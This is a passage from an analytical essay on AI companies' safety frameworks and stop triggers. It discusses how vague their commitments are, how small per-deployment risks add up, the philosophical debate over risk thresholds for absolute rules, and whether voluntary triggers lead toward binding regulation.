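Stop triggers come from the last part of the framework, where even the combined best practices score only 39%. Part of the reason is probably scientific, since nobody has a reliable way to connect a test score to a catastrophe. Weak governance is harder to excuse, because a company needs no new science to put an executive in charge of risk. The median score for doing so was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies also scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

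Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. A company that promises it "may consider" a pause can keep its word without ever pausing. Some revisions had also weakened commitments or made them less specific. Without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had learned something or backed down.

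These scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a reckless company with a long framework might score higher than a careful one with a short framework. The researchers checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was, and their scoring involved judgement. The results are also from 2025, and Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since rewritten. But the finding about vagueness still holds because it concerns the wording itself.

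Developers do have a legitimate reason to move a threshold, since early guesses can be badly wrong. OpenAI was afraid to release GPT-2 in 2019, but few people today would want to ban models of that strength. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected any threshold set now to look "pretty silly" later.

An organization can keep this flexibility and still make it hard to abuse. It could tighten a trigger immediately, but loosen one only after publishing the old wording, the new wording and the reason, and then waiting 90 days. The looser version should not apply to an incident already under way or a model already trained, because by then somebody has a strong stake in the decision. At the bank, any loosening should require approval from someone outside the collections department.

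### Small risks add up

Suppose 100 organizations each run an AI agent with a 0.5% chance per year of crossing the same red line. Each has promised to stop if its own risk exceeds 1%, so all may continue. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one agent crosses the line in a year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, even though every organization has kept its promise.

| Number of deployments | Chance of at least one crossing per year, at 0.5% each | Risk each could run if the total had to stay below 1% |
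|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 39% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.001% |

Philosophers have debated the same problem about absolute moral rules. Suppose someone believes that it is always wrong to punish an innocent person, but can never be sure that a defendant is guilty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply the rule. If it forbids any punishment that might fall on an innocent person, no court can punish anyone. If it applies only when the defendant is certainly innocent, it will almost never apply. The third option is to set a probability of innocence above which the court may not punish. An organization with an absolute ban on some AI behaviour faces the same choice, because no test can prove that a system will never do the forbidden thing.

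In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that cut-offs lead to contradictions. In their example, two skiers are each about to start a separate avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. His moral code requires him to shoot a murderer but forbids him ever to shoot someone who is causing the avalanche unknowingly, and he cannot tell which kind each skier is.

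If his cut-off is 5% and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, he may shoot either one. But he may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 2 × 0.04 − 0.04², or 7.84%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that he could try to avoid this result by judging each shot separately. Then he would be allowed to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one, which seems absurd.

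*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty: a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends the cut-off, arguing that it works if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to his own 4% risk of dying innocent, which is below the limit. No skier faces the 7.84% risk, so none can object to it.

This defence works for AI systems that endanger different people. If 100 hospitals each run a billing assistant, a patient normally deals with only one and has no reason to object to the combined risk. But Huemer, as well as Jackson and Smith, pointed out that the problem returns when several acts threaten the same person. The most serious red lines concern this second kind of case. If 100 companies each run an agent that might cause an epidemic, every resident faces all 100 risks and can object to the full 39% risk.

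Huemer's second objection is that a limit per person ignores how many people are at risk. A 5% cut-off would allow someone to expose 1,000 people to a 4% risk of death, which would kill 40 of them on average, but would forbid exposing one person to a 6% risk.

A shared risk budget would deal with both objections by limiting the total risk first and then dividing it. If the total for 100 deployments had to stay below 1%, each could run a risk of about 0.01%, one-fiftieth of the 0.5% in the example. The 101st organization would have to make its system safer or take over part of another organization's share, and could no longer defend its agent on the grounds that 0.5% is small.

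In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney finds such budgets implausible for individuals. He thinks it would be strange if one person were allowed to take a risk and another were not, merely because the second had used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget". His own solution is to judge each choice separately, but he admits that this has a drawback. If 1,000 people each take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, each may be acting permissibly, yet at least one innocent person will almost certainly die (99.996%).

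His objection is much weaker for organizations. A regulator can refuse a permit to a new factory because existing ones already pollute the air as much as the law allows, and few people find that strange. Deciding who should get the shares is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a principle from Sven Ove Hansson, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A regulator following this principle would give shares to the deployments that most benefit the people they endanger, rather than simply to whoever applied first.

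Nobody could verify by observation that a risk budget of 0.01% a year was being met, since this would take about 30,000 years of combined operation across all deployments without a crossing. A regulator would do better to ration something it can count, such as the number of agents that can run commands on a power grid's control systems.

The other weakness is that the risks may not be independent. If all 100 agents run on the same model, a shared flaw may make them all fail on the same day. If they always failed together, the chance of at least one crossing would fall from 39% to 0.5%, but any failure would mean 100 crossings. Under a budget based only on the chance of a first crossing, this would count as a great improvement. The regulator should therefore also limit how many critical systems depend on one model.

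Organizations can add up the risks of their deployments without waiting for a regulator. A hospital with 20 deployments, each with a 0.5% risk, has a total risk of about 9.5% if the risks are independent. Someone at the hospital should be responsible for the total risk as well as the 20 individual ones.

### Do company triggers prepare for binding rules or replace them?

Supporters of binding rules disagree about whether voluntary triggers help their cause. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026), the engineering professor Philippe Fauchet argues that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them". Yet he also wants the leading companies to agree on limits and ways to verify them, then take that agreement to governments. He evidently regards voluntary limits as a useful first step but insufficient on their own.

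Recent history partly supports him. The companies in SaferAI's study published their frameworks voluntarily. The EU's Code of Practice then required its signatories to have a framework, and California's SB 53 required large developers to publish theirs. Legislators could build on the voluntary frameworks, which did not prevent a law in either place.

But both sets of rules leave much of the content to the companies. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises to stop when a model raises novices' success rate by 10 percentage points could be fined for continuing at 12, while one that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" runs little risk of a fine. The law therefore gives companies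 a reason to be vague unless it also sets minimum requirements.

So far, company triggers have helped create a legal duty to have a rule, but they have postponed the argument about how strict the rule must be. This matters less for deployers, since a parliament is unlikely to leave AI unregulated just because a hospital has a good internal policy.

Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that strict binding rules could work. One at a leading AI company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. If they are right, voluntary triggers may be the best protection available. But they were talking about self-improvement, which is so hard to define that even a small improvement to a compiler might count. An inspector could much more easily check whether a company can shut down its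 model on request, or whether it runs tests without live monitoring, so binding rules could start with these checks.

Legislators could also take the strictest commitment that any company has made on each of SaferAI's criteria and require it of all twelve companies. That would triple the median score. A company could hardly call a requirement impossible if a competitor had already promised to meet it, and the competitor's promise would no longer put it at a disadvantage.
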